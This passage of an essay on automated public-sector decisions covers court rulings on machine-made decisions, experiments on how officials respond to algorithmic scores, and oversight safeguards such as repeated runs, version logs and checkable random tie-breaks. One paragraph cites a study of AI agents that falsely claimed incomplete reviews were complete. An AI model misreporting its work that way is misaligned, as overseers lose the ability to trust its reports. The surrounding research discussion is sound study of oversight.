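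In Austria, section 18 of the General Administrative Procedure Act requires an official with authority to approve a written decision to sign it. If the document is electronic, the official can instead use a procedure that proves her identity and the document's authenticity. Without such approval, no decision comes into existence. This rule would prevent a program from issuing refusals that no authorised person had approved. It would be less effective against a chairman who let other people use his name, because a signature can prove that someone approved a decision without proving that she considered it.

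Canadian judges have faced this question in cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applicants' details and helps immigration officers write their notes. In Haghshenas (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had decided his case. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the material. It then assessed whether the decision was reasonable, and considered the use of software irrelevant to that assessment.

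This approach keeps the officer and her department answerable, and judges do not have to investigate every program on an official's computer. But it assumes that the decision before the court contains everything that matters. If the software had sorted the applications or suggested the wording of a refusal, reasonable notes would not show whether the officer had reached her conclusion independently.

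In 2018, Australia's Full Federal Court ruled by two judges to one that the tax office was not bound by a computer-generated letter. An officer had produced the letter from a template in 2014. It told the taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, that paying about A$839,000 by a certain date would clear his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and that nobody at the tax office had decided to cancel the remaining interest.

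The majority's view was sensible in that the government should not always have to honour a clerical error at public expense. But its test puts the risk on the person who relied on the letter. If the same test applied to the retired man, a council could withdraw an automated award by arguing that no official had decided to pay him. An automated refusal might not count as a decision either, which could leave him with nothing to appeal. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law should not depend on a human mental process now that automated systems make decisions.

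The Australian court and McMahon differed on whether a government could disown its software's output because they were answering different questions. The Australian judges asked whether anyone had exercised a particular legal power, whereas McMahon asked whether the government had caused a constitutional injury, which it could do whether or not anyone had thought properly about each grant. A fair rule for automated decisions would follow McMahon's approach to answerability and let people hold an authority to the output they receive from its system, at least where they have reasonably relied on it.

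### Vendors, legislators and chance

A vendor may settle more cases than any official, because it usually chooses the model and its default settings. But it has no public power of its own and normally answers only to its customers. The EU Court of Justice made such companies more accountable in the SCHUFA case. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. The court held that a score is itself a decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

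The judges reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would have left a gap in people's legal protection. The lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing. Many authorities that buy scores from a vendor are in the lender's position. The ruling gives the vendor duties under data protection law but no power to grant or refuse a benefit. The authority must still answer for relying on the score.

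The legislature decides whether to allow automation. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets the responsible minister's decisions be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A decision can therefore exist without an official's mental process, which avoids the problem in the Australian case, and a human officer is responsible for each computer. The provision covers national benefits but not a council's decisions on housing benefit. It authorises the use of a computer without approving any particular threshold, prompt or model, so someone still needs to be responsible for those choices.

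People remain responsible for an outcome determined by chance, because a random draw has no legal authority and involves no weighing of reasons. When a council draws lots for a school place, the people who adopted the rule are responsible for the choice to use a draw, and the people who run it must show that they ran it properly. If the temperature setting of a language model decides a benefit claim, whoever allowed a random draw to affect the claim is responsible, even if they never realised that they had done so.

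### Can an authority hand the choice over?

English law has long held that a person given a power by Parliament generally cannot pass it to someone else without permission. The Court of Appeal recognised an exception for government departments in the Carltona case of 1943. A minister's officials may act for him because he could not make every decision himself and because he answers for them to Parliament.

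A minister can also give a power away without admitting it. In Lavender (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused because his policy was to withhold permission unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had signed the decision but his policy had effectively let the agriculture minister make it. An officer who always follows a model's recommendation may be giving away the power to decide in the same way.

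Some go further and argue that people should make certain choices even if a statute would allow a model to make them. Choosing between lawful outcomes often means deciding which interests matter more. In a democracy, the public should be able to question, persuade or remove whoever makes that judgement. Nobody can do any of this to a model, so the judgement has to be made by a person or an elected body.

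A defender of automation can answer that people also exercise judgement when they adopt a rule in advance. Councillors who vote to give poorer districts twice the weight of richer ones in siting car chargers have made such a judgement, even if a program then selects the sites. This answer is convincing if the councillors understand the rule they are adopting. It does not cover Fox, who adopted whatever definition of DEI ChatGPT applied. Whether an accountable person chose the criterion therefore matters more than whether a person performed the last step.

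Another answer is that some choices are too trivial to need a human decision-maker. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes choosing for a reason from picking without one. A shopper facing identical cans of soup has no reason to prefer one, so she picks. Likewise, an authority with no reason to prefer one outcome loses nothing by letting a machine or a random draw pick.

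"Trivial" can mean two things here. Choosing which of the two children gets the last place at a school is trivial in the philosophers' sense if their claims are exactly equal, even though the place matters greatly to both. An online fishing licence, which Pasquale would allow authorities to automate, is trivial because little depends on it. The retired man's claim is trivial in neither sense, because he needs the money and the law sets a test for whether he gets it.

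Someone also has to establish that a choice is trivial before handing it to software, and a model's near-tie between "grant" and "refuse" is not evidence of that. A choice that is harmless once can become harmful if software makes it the same way every time. There may be no reason to prefer either outcome in any single case, but a program that breaks every tie against twins would, over the years, keep many pairs of twins out of the schools they wanted.

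### An owner for each choice

The right owner depends on why more than one outcome is available:

| Why outcomes compete | Who should own the choice | What to leave to software or chance |
|---|---|---|
| The law permits several measures, such as a fine or a closure | The official who holds the power | Listing the options and similar past cases |
| The right answer is uncertain, such as an asylum seeker's age | The official who weighs the evidence, subject to a court or tribunal | Identifying missing or conflicting evidence |
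| The claims tie exactly, as with the last school place | The authority that publishes the tie-breaking rule | Carrying out the draw |
| Public aims conflict, as with car chargers | Elected councillors or the legislature | Calculating what each plan would achieve |

When the answer is uncertain, the official is responsible for a judgement rather than a free choice. When aims conflict, an official who applies the councillors' weights must be able to show that she applied them, but she does not need to defend the weights.

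The choice of model, threshold and prompt affects all four kinds of case. Often only technical staff or a vendor will understand the alternatives, so they should explain what each one would change and for whom. The authority should then openly adopt one and answer for it. An engineer can measure which of two equally accurate classifiers wrongly refuses more pensioners, but councillors or senior officials with the legal power to set policy should decide which to use.

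## Does the official with the last word really decide?

Suppose an officer reads the model's recommendation to refuse the retired man's claim, looks at his file and signs the refusal. The council must answer for the decision, but the man may still wonder whether the officer's judgement made any difference. We could test this by changing the recommendation for an arbitrary reason, such as a new random draw or a switch to an equally accurate model, and seeing whether she still refused him. If she would have paid him instead, the draw or the choice of model determined the outcome rather than her judgement.

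Researchers can randomly vary what officials see across thousands of cases and compare the outcomes. They have to compare across cases because the same officer can't decide the same claim twice with a fresh mind.

### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers do similar work to officials in public authorities, reading files and choosing between people under time pressure, although university admission is not always a public authority's decision. The university had stopped relying on standardised tests during the pandemic and applications had risen, so it wanted a score to help officers decide where to direct their attention.

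The researchers built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, including grades, courses and essays. They trained one on the previous year's admissions decisions and the other on the previous two years'. On a common accuracy measure, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 respectively. Each model estimated an applicant's chance of admission, which officers saw as a decile from 1 to 10.

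The two models put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles, most often in the middle of the range. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to display, and the officers did not know which model it came from. Because neither model was known to be inferior, the researchers could use predictive multiplicity to vary the scores without deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants, which would have been unethical.

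They wanted to measure algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much a decision changes when the official sees the more favourable of two outputs about the same person:

$$AS = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(H_i) - Y_i(L_i)]$$

Here $Y_i(H_i)$ is 1 if officers would admit applicant $i$ after seeing the higher score and 0 if they would not, $Y_i(L_i)$ is the same for the lower score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all applicants about whom the models disagree. If officers admitted 40% of these applicants when shown the higher score and 30% when shown the lower, sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. The measure does not require knowing who deserved a place, so it also suits discretionary decisions that have no single right answer.

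The results were as follows, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors:

| Applicants | Number | Admitted with lower score shown | Admitted with higher score shown | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.23) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.56 (−0.34 to 1.46) |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.42 (−0.23 to 1.07) |

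Every range includes zero, so chance could explain the small advantage of a higher score. The effect was also only about half a point in size among applicants whom at least one model had placed in the top two deciles. Officers admitted more people in this group, and an influence should have been easier to detect there.

Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. Few people got in, so an advantage of 0.42 percentage points would raise an applicant's chances by about a tenth, and 1.07 points by more than a quarter. The average effect could also be near zero because some officers followed the score while others reacted against it.

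The results for larger disagreements are harder to interpret. When the two scores were three deciles apart, officers admitted about 4.0% of applicants when shown the higher score and 1.6% when shown the lower. At five deciles apart, the pattern reversed, but that comparison is based on only about a dozen admissions. Lee and colleagues regard such swings as noise, since a real influence should grow with the gap. However, their breakdown appears to contain a sign error, because it lists a negative effect at three deciles for applicants whom Model 1 favoured, although the admission rates beside it are 5.3% with the higher score and 1.6% with the lower.

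### Did the officers filter the scores or ignore them?

The officers may have valued the scores but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same, which would have filtered out most of the arbitrary variation. Or they may have relied on the essays and letters and hardly used the scores. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their experiment.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs. But the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions, so the rates would have risen in the same way even if no officer had looked at the score. A third group of applications with no score would have helped show whether the tool influenced anyone.

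Whether the officers filtered the score or ignored it makes no difference to an applicant who got an unlucky one. But an authority that wants to apply the result elsewhere needs to know which they did, because officers who ignore a score they find unhelpful might still follow a tool they trusted more.

The university's arrangements also made the scores easy to disregard. Officers saw a rough decile rather than a recommendation to admit or reject, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. The officers were experienced, and they had recommendation letters that neither model had used. The experiment did not vary any of these conditions, so it cannot show which mattered. A benefits officer who receives the word "refuse" and a finished letter works under very different conditions.

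### Reviewers who miss the worst mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface design and how far people must account for their decisions. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice.

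Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, assume that a reviewer can catch the machine's mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. The participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. A group of 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

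Reviewing the estimates made them slightly worse. The unchanged estimates were off by 17.4 percentile points on average, and those that participants could adjust were off by 18.0. Participants also changed the least accurate estimates less often and by smaller amounts. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with errors of at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the estimates with these large errors by 9.6 points and the others by 11.3.

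These participants changed 63% of all the estimates they could adjust, so they were not rubber-stamping. Counting how often officials depart from the software therefore cannot prove that they exercise real judgement. The participants probably struggled because they had the same nine facts as the model and no feedback, so they had no way to tell which estimates were badly wrong. The experiment is strong evidence against reviewers who have no information beyond the software's, but weaker evidence about an officer who can find out more, for example by telephoning the retired man's niece.

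Training may reduce automation bias without improving judgement in general. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

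### When a score becomes a recommendation

In Kentucky, an official used to telephone a judge soon after an arrest and describe the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided on bail within a few minutes. The official could mention the defendant's risk level from a checklist, on which up to 5 points was low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. In June 2011, a new law kept the checklist but recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

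*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. It compares about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to what would have been expected without the law, based on high-risk cases. Because the law also required the call to include the risk level, some of that increase came from judges who had not previously considered it. After allowing for these judges, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the boundary with high risk.

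She suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In her model, a judge weighs the harm of jailing a defendant against the blame that would follow if he were released and then reoffended or missed court. To use invented figures, suppose the judge sees a 20% chance that he would do either, and expects that requiring money bail would keep him in jail half the time. If jailing him has a weight of 1 and the blame a weight of 4, requiring money scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and releasing him scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the judge chooses the lower score and requires money. If a recommendation to release him halves the blame, releasing him scores only 0.4, and the judge releases him even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

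The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have been deferring to the law rather than protecting themselves. Either way, they decided differently on the same prediction when it came with a recommendation.

This could make arbitrary variation matter much more than it did at the university. An admissions officer can treat two neighbouring deciles as equivalent, but in Kentucky a defendant with 13 points got a recommendation for release and one with 14 did not. An equally accurate checklist that gave the first defendant one more point would have removed the recommendation. Albright did not test rival checklists, but her findings suggest that some judges would then have required money for release.

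The pressure can also come from voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of US judges who faced competitive partisan elections, found that they were much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

How often officials agree with a tool is a poor measure of its influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, followed them 70% of the time. Many of those judges might have made the same decisions without it. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges this assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

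### Child protection workers and faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child abuse hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The workers decided whether to send an investigator, but above a certain level of risk they needed a supervisor's approval not to send one. A software fault entered wrong information into some of the calculations, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. This created something close to an experiment that would be unethical to run on purpose.

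De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the other cases. More than half of the investigations in the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. The workers were evidently noticing real risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

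They were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had mistakenly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all the calls it had marked. The tool influenced them in other cases too. Among families whose correct score called for an investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards.

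De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still find the correct information in the county's records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study examined past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. The errors were also usually small. Correcting a faulty score is easier than choosing between two equally accurate models that disagree about a family. A worker may find the fact the score missed in the records, but there may be no mistake to find when the models disagree.

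*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child going into foster care. The teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions. The sample numbered 4,681.

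Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases the teams reviewed with access to the tool. The teams achieved this without changing the overall rate of investigation or investigating more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the tool prompted them to discuss matters it did not measure, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. The researchers estimate that the teams with the tool made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, although they could not legally test the algorithm by itself.

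This trial offers another way to interpret the admissions experiment. A tool can help officials even if they don't respond to its exact output, because it may draw their attention to a file rather than supply a conclusion. For instance, if the council's model listed "no written agreement" as a point to check, the officer could ask the retired man's niece about it, whatever the model recommended.

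### Showing officials more than one answer

Researchers do not yet seem to have repeated the admissions experiment with officials who receive drafts from a language model. Such a draft combines a recommendation with reasons and finished wording, so it probably influences officials more than a decile does. An official who sees a single fluent draft also cannot tell from it that another run might have recommended the opposite outcome.

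Some evidence suggests that visible conflict in a model's output would make people more careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when its explanations contained inconsistencies. In another part of the study, people who noticed signs of unreliability examined the answers more thoroughly. A council that edited all the inconsistencies out of its drafts could therefore remove a useful warning.

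Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested showing people several answers at once. They asked 348 people in Japan to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants made their own prediction, read the advice of one, three or five simple models, and then made a final decision. Each model got exactly 35 of 50 cases right, but the models often disagreed about individuals. GPT-4o turned the models' reasons into short explanations.

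Three advisers improved accuracy compared with one on the income and dating tasks, but not on reoffending, and five brought no further gain. With three advisers, this is how people responded when they had initially disagreed with the majority:

| Task | Kept their own right answer: advisers unanimous | Kept it: advisers split 2–1 | Switched to the right answer: advisers unanimous | Switched: advisers split 2–1 |
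|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting model made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also much less likely to accept a correction. Disagreement seems to have made them rely more on their own judgment without making them better at telling good advice from bad. With five models advising, a four-to-one split still helped people improve on their first answers, but a three-to-two split did not. One participant wrote that the disagreement was confusing.

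These participants were not officials, and they had only a short profile to work from. An officer who saw that seven runs had recommended refusal and three payment could go back to the file to settle the matter. If she had no time for that, the split might only confuse her too, or she might take the majority as the answer.

### What helps an official to judge for herself

The best-supported condition for a real decision is that the official has evidence the software lacks. Admissions officers had letters, hotline workers had the call and the records, and both groups resisted misleading scores better than the students in Switzerland, who had only the facts the model used. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Information from outside the algorithm, such as a defendant's homelessness, helped to predict these judges'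 decisions but not those of the weaker judges. Access to such evidence is a minimum condition, but officials must also be able to pick out what matters. The men who cancelled the humanities grants did not meet that minimum, because they had not read the applications.

Expertise helps an official to recognise what matters, but the evidence for this is less direct. The hotline workers had practised making these decisions without a score, and the study does not show whether recruits who had always worked with one would have noticed the same errors. They might not have, which could become a problem for a council whose new officers learn to assess tenancies by reading a model's drafts.

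The effect of time is hard to separate from that of the other conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software, and Kentucky's judges had only minutes. But the child protection teams also had to decide within minutes, and they did well, with one member looking up records while another took notes. How much time an official needs to examine the evidence depends on the size of the file and how many people share the work. A Nevada referee with five minutes to rule on an unemployment appeal would hardly have time to read a transcript, let alone check a draft ruling against it.

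The order of work also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in simulated cases and gave them advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they had formed a view. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it first. If the officer reads the retired man's file and notes her own conclusion before she opens the draft, she will at least know whether the draft has changed her mind.

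The official also needs to be free to depart from the output without being punished for it. The child protection teams had full autonomy, while judges facing an election soon departed less from recommendations to detain. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months observing a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They concluded that algorithms can support professional discretion if the agency's rules, training and resources support it too. An officer has little freedom to reject a draft if she misses her daily target whenever she does so.

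Officials can use this freedom badly. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, which Lee and colleagues summarise, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, another study they cite found that workers' judgement narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In both places, the people with the last word really were deciding.

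## What oversight would be needed?

An officer who checks the retired man's claim carefully can catch a misread rent or a missing bank statement, but not a hand-picked model or a recommendation that would have changed on a second run. Other people have to look for those faults at other times. Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes three forms of human supervision: people can test and approve a system before an authority uses it, watch it and step in while it runs, or review each output before it becomes a decision. An authority can combine these forms, and can also look for faults after the person receives the decision.

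Each fault needs its own safeguard:

| Fault | Safeguard | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes between runs | Repeat the run and send disagreements to an official | Officers' time | Answers that are consistently wrong |
| An equally accurate model would disagree | Compare several models and record the reasons for choosing one | Building or renting several models | The choice may still be arbitrary |
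| The provider changes the model | Log the version and rerun fixed test claims | Storage and regular testing | Changes that the test claims miss |
| The official follows the draft | Have her reach and write her own view first | Slower decisions | Her own mistakes and biases |
| Someone rigs a tie-break | Publish the rule and let people check the draw | Very little | Whether the claims were really equal |
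| Similar people get different results | Audit patterns across decisions | Staff and access to files | Harm done before the audit |

### Testing on old claims

The council should first decide whether the task suits a system whose answers vary. Coglianese argues in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* that US agencies may rely on an AI tool if they can validate it by showing that it performs as intended and achieves justified objectives. Officials can compare the tool's answers with known outcomes for a task that an agency repeats often, but not for a one-off policy question. For example, ChatGPT will recommend lowering the US ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion, but the Environmental Protection Agency sets only one such standard, so a success rate could not show that the advice is sound.

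A council decides many tenancy claims, so it can test a system on past ones. It might take 500 closed claims with verified answers and run each one ten times through several models. It should count how many individual answers change as well as how many are right. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a test in which a language model compared answers from two closely matched systems. Repeating the test unchanged altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes but moved the total score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

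Repeating identical requests can also make a system look steadier than it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five models that return a decision with a probability, and four of them gave the same decision both times on all 50 repeated questions. One of the four was Jev, which also changed none of its decisions over 96 repeated requests in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). But when the researchers reworded the instructions, Jev changed 4 of 48 decisions. The council should therefore also vary the wording of its instructions and the order of the documents. It also needs a large test, because a system that changed 3% of its answers would still show no changes in 96 requests about one time in 20.

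Several officers should each decide some of the same files without help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement between people than between models on the legal questions it tested. If the council's officers also disagree more than its models do, the system might reduce variation. Without this comparison, the council could reject a system for being inconsistent when its own staff are more so.

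A council can learn as much from where its repeated decisions disagree as from how often they do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to classify each of 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents eight times, as admitting the gap, leaving it out or falsely claiming to be complete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. Of the 69 splits, 43 were between leaving out the gap and making a false claim. If a council's splits clustered around tolerated arrears, for example, it would know that its instructions explained that part of the commercial-basis test badly.

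### Recording the choice of model

The council could give its auditor a dated plan before training begins, so that the auditor could detect a hand-picked model. The plan would list the types of model, settings and random seeds to try, the test claims, the measure for comparing models, and the rule for choosing between models that do equally well. The council would have to explain any departure from it.

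Cobbe and colleagues recommend similar records as part of what they call reviewability. They divide automated decision-making into four stages: commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions and investigating the results. At each stage, people should record what a later reviewer is likely to need, including the approaches that developers tried and discarded. Suppliers may hold some of this information, so the contract should let the authority inspect it. Cobbe and colleagues observe that organisations sometimes conceal such information or don't think to record it.

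In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis propose comparable duties for US agencies that use language models to write rules. An agency would have to explain how it chose, developed and prompted its model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers the results reliable. They base this on court decisions that require agencies to defend the assumptions in their mathematical models. Their standards concern general rules rather than individual claims, but a council that could not explain these things about a benefits system would have little reason to trust it.

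A council that follows its plan can show that nobody picked the model in order to refuse the retired man, but not that this model is right about him and an equally accurate alternative is wrong.

### Ties that people can check

Three people can supervise a draw for one school place, but not the thousands of ties that software breaks over a year. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a method for choosing which airport passengers to search. Each morning, officials choose a secret random number and commit to it by publishing a sealed version that they cannot later alter. They then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number. The sum and a passenger's name together determine whether they search that passenger. At the end of the day they reveal the secret number, and anyone can check the selections.

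A council could use the same method with reference numbers it had assigned before any tie arose. Officials could not favour an applicant by changing the secret number after seeing the dice, and applicants could not predict the result.

This would show that the council had followed its rule, but it would not justify using a draw. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a version in which passengers can verify that officials selected them correctly without learning whether they were on a search list or were picked at random. That may suit airport security, but a benefit claimant is entitled to know whether the choice was random.

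### What to keep from each run

For each claim, the council should log the model version, the full prompt, the documents supplied, the settings and every output, including any the officer discarded. It should also record when she opened the draft and what she changed. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

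The council must store the output itself, because rerunning the model may not reproduce it. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a test in which a model identified the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with the same prompts, version and seed, and a temperature of zero both times. The model divided only 30 of the judgments into the same issues in both runs.

Logging the model's version is easy to overlook. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of Jev in its main tests and did not record which version it received. A separate test that day did record the version, but a council might have no such backup when the retired man appeals. Since providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, the council should also rerun a fixed set of test claims every week, including some close ones.

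Ferrari Zumbini uses "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, and compares the logs to the minutes or case file in an ordinary procedure. She probably expects too much of logs when she describes them as a way to reconstruct every step. A complete log would record what the model received and produced in the retired man's case, but not why the low rent counted for more than his regular payments.

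Cobbe and colleagues warn that logging everything would take vast amounts of storage, endanger people's privacy and leave reviewers with too much to read. Benefit files contain bank statements and medical details, so the council should limit who can open the logs and record who does. It should also keep them for as long as someone can challenge the decision. Keeping them only for the EU's six-month minimum would not have been enough in the Dover case, where the council was still defending its decision three years later.

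### What eleven runs can settle

Suppose that each run of the retired man's claim has a 0.55 chance of recommending payment, independently of the others. A council that relies on one run will refuse him 45% of the time. It might instead run the claim eleven times and follow the majority, which will be for refusal if five or fewer runs recommend payment:

$$P(\text{majority refuses}) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.55^k \, 0.45^{11-k} \approx 0.37$$

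Ten extra runs therefore reduce his chance of refusal only from 45% to 37%. The council would need about 270 runs to bring it below 5%. Even then, it would have learned only which result this model produces more often, and that result could still be wrong about his tenancy.

Repetition is more useful for deciding which claims an officer should examine. This table also shows what happens if the council sends her every claim on which at least two of the eleven runs disagree with the rest:

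| Chance that one run recommends payment | Chance that the majority refuses | Chance that the claim goes to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 8% | 89% |
| 0.95 | Less than 0.001% | 10% |

The council has to decide how much disagreement between runs to allow. Suppose a single run gives the more common answer 99% of the time on 900 claims and 55% of the time on another 100. If the council requires all runs to agree, it will send officers about 194 claims. If it allows one run to differ, it will send them about 103, and fewer than two of the 100 difficult claims will go unreviewed.

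Cooper and colleagues' method withholds a prediction when models disagree too much. They proved that withholding a prediction that would contradict an existing one always raises measured self-consistency. A council could therefore make almost any system look consistent by referring more claims instead of deciding them automatically, so it should publish the share it refers whenever it describes a system as consistent.

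Taking a vote among several answers is not a reliable way to correct mistakes. Zhang and colleagues combined three answers to each question about a contract, but their results did not show that this improved accuracy.

### When models disagree

Running several models can reveal disagreements that repeated runs of one model would miss. In the earlier example, two classifiers tested on 1,000 claims each made 100 mistakes and disagreed about 80 of the claims. If officers examined those 80 and decided them all correctly, the council would avoid 40 of the 100 mistakes that either classifier would have made alone. The other 60, which both classifiers made, would go unnoticed.

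Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, distinguish two errors in such referrals. Referring a case that the system decided correctly creates unnecessary work for an expert, while failing to refer one that it decided wrongly may harm someone. If the council used the first classifier and referred all 80 disputed claims, it would make the first error 40 times and the second 60 times. Making one error less often usually makes the other more frequent, so the council has to decide which matters more.

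Their own method combines how far a group of models agrees with how much each model's prediction shifts after slight changes to its internal representation of the case. In their experiments, using a group instead of a single model substantially reduced unchecked mistakes and moderately increased referrals. Fairly small groups did almost as well as a much larger one.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter rule on medical images, under which groups of two, five or ten models made a prediction only if all of them agreed. These predictions were more accurate, but the rule left more images for doctors. On chest X-rays, the models still agreed on some wrong answers. Adding more models would not reveal such mistakes, but officers could find some by checking a random sample of the claims on which every model agrees.

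Referring a claim when one model reports low confidence takes fewer resources, but how well this works depends on the model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested whether models changed their verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Referring every verdict with confidence below 90% would have caught all 23 of GPT-6's changed verdicts but missed 70% of Qwen3.5's.

An authority with too few officials could decide disputed cases by a fixed rule. Singh and Castillo compared their lowest-score rule for inmates with three others, including one that combined the scorecards and one that chose a scorecard at random for each inmate. The lowest-score rule best balanced the two kinds of mistake. They describe it as a built-in appeal, because it gives people the result they might have won by objecting. They recommend it for punitive decisions, where a mistake harms the person, but accept that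 it carries some risk to public safety.

For housing benefit, the council could require an officer to check every proposed refusal, but only those proposed payments on which the models disagree. This would protect claimants better than applying the same rule to refusals and payments, though it would cost public money when all the models wrongly proposed payment.

### What the officer should see and write

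Noting her own view before opening any output will help the officer, but will not make her independent of the software. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made a first assessment and then saw an AI system's advice. In their final assessments, they gave the advice almost as much weight as their own first view, and they relied on it more under time pressure. The council should still keep the officer's note so a later reviewer can compare it with her final decision.

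How sure the officer is of her first view may also matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, though this analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people. Being confident doesn't make her right, so her note should name the facts and the rule she relied on.

If the runs disagree, the official should see the best case for each outcome and the facts on which the runs conflict, not just how many runs reached each one. She might see from the two arguments that the decision depends on whether the niece would have enforced the rent, which she can ask about. Showing both sides takes longer, and there is little direct evidence yet that it improves officials' decisions.

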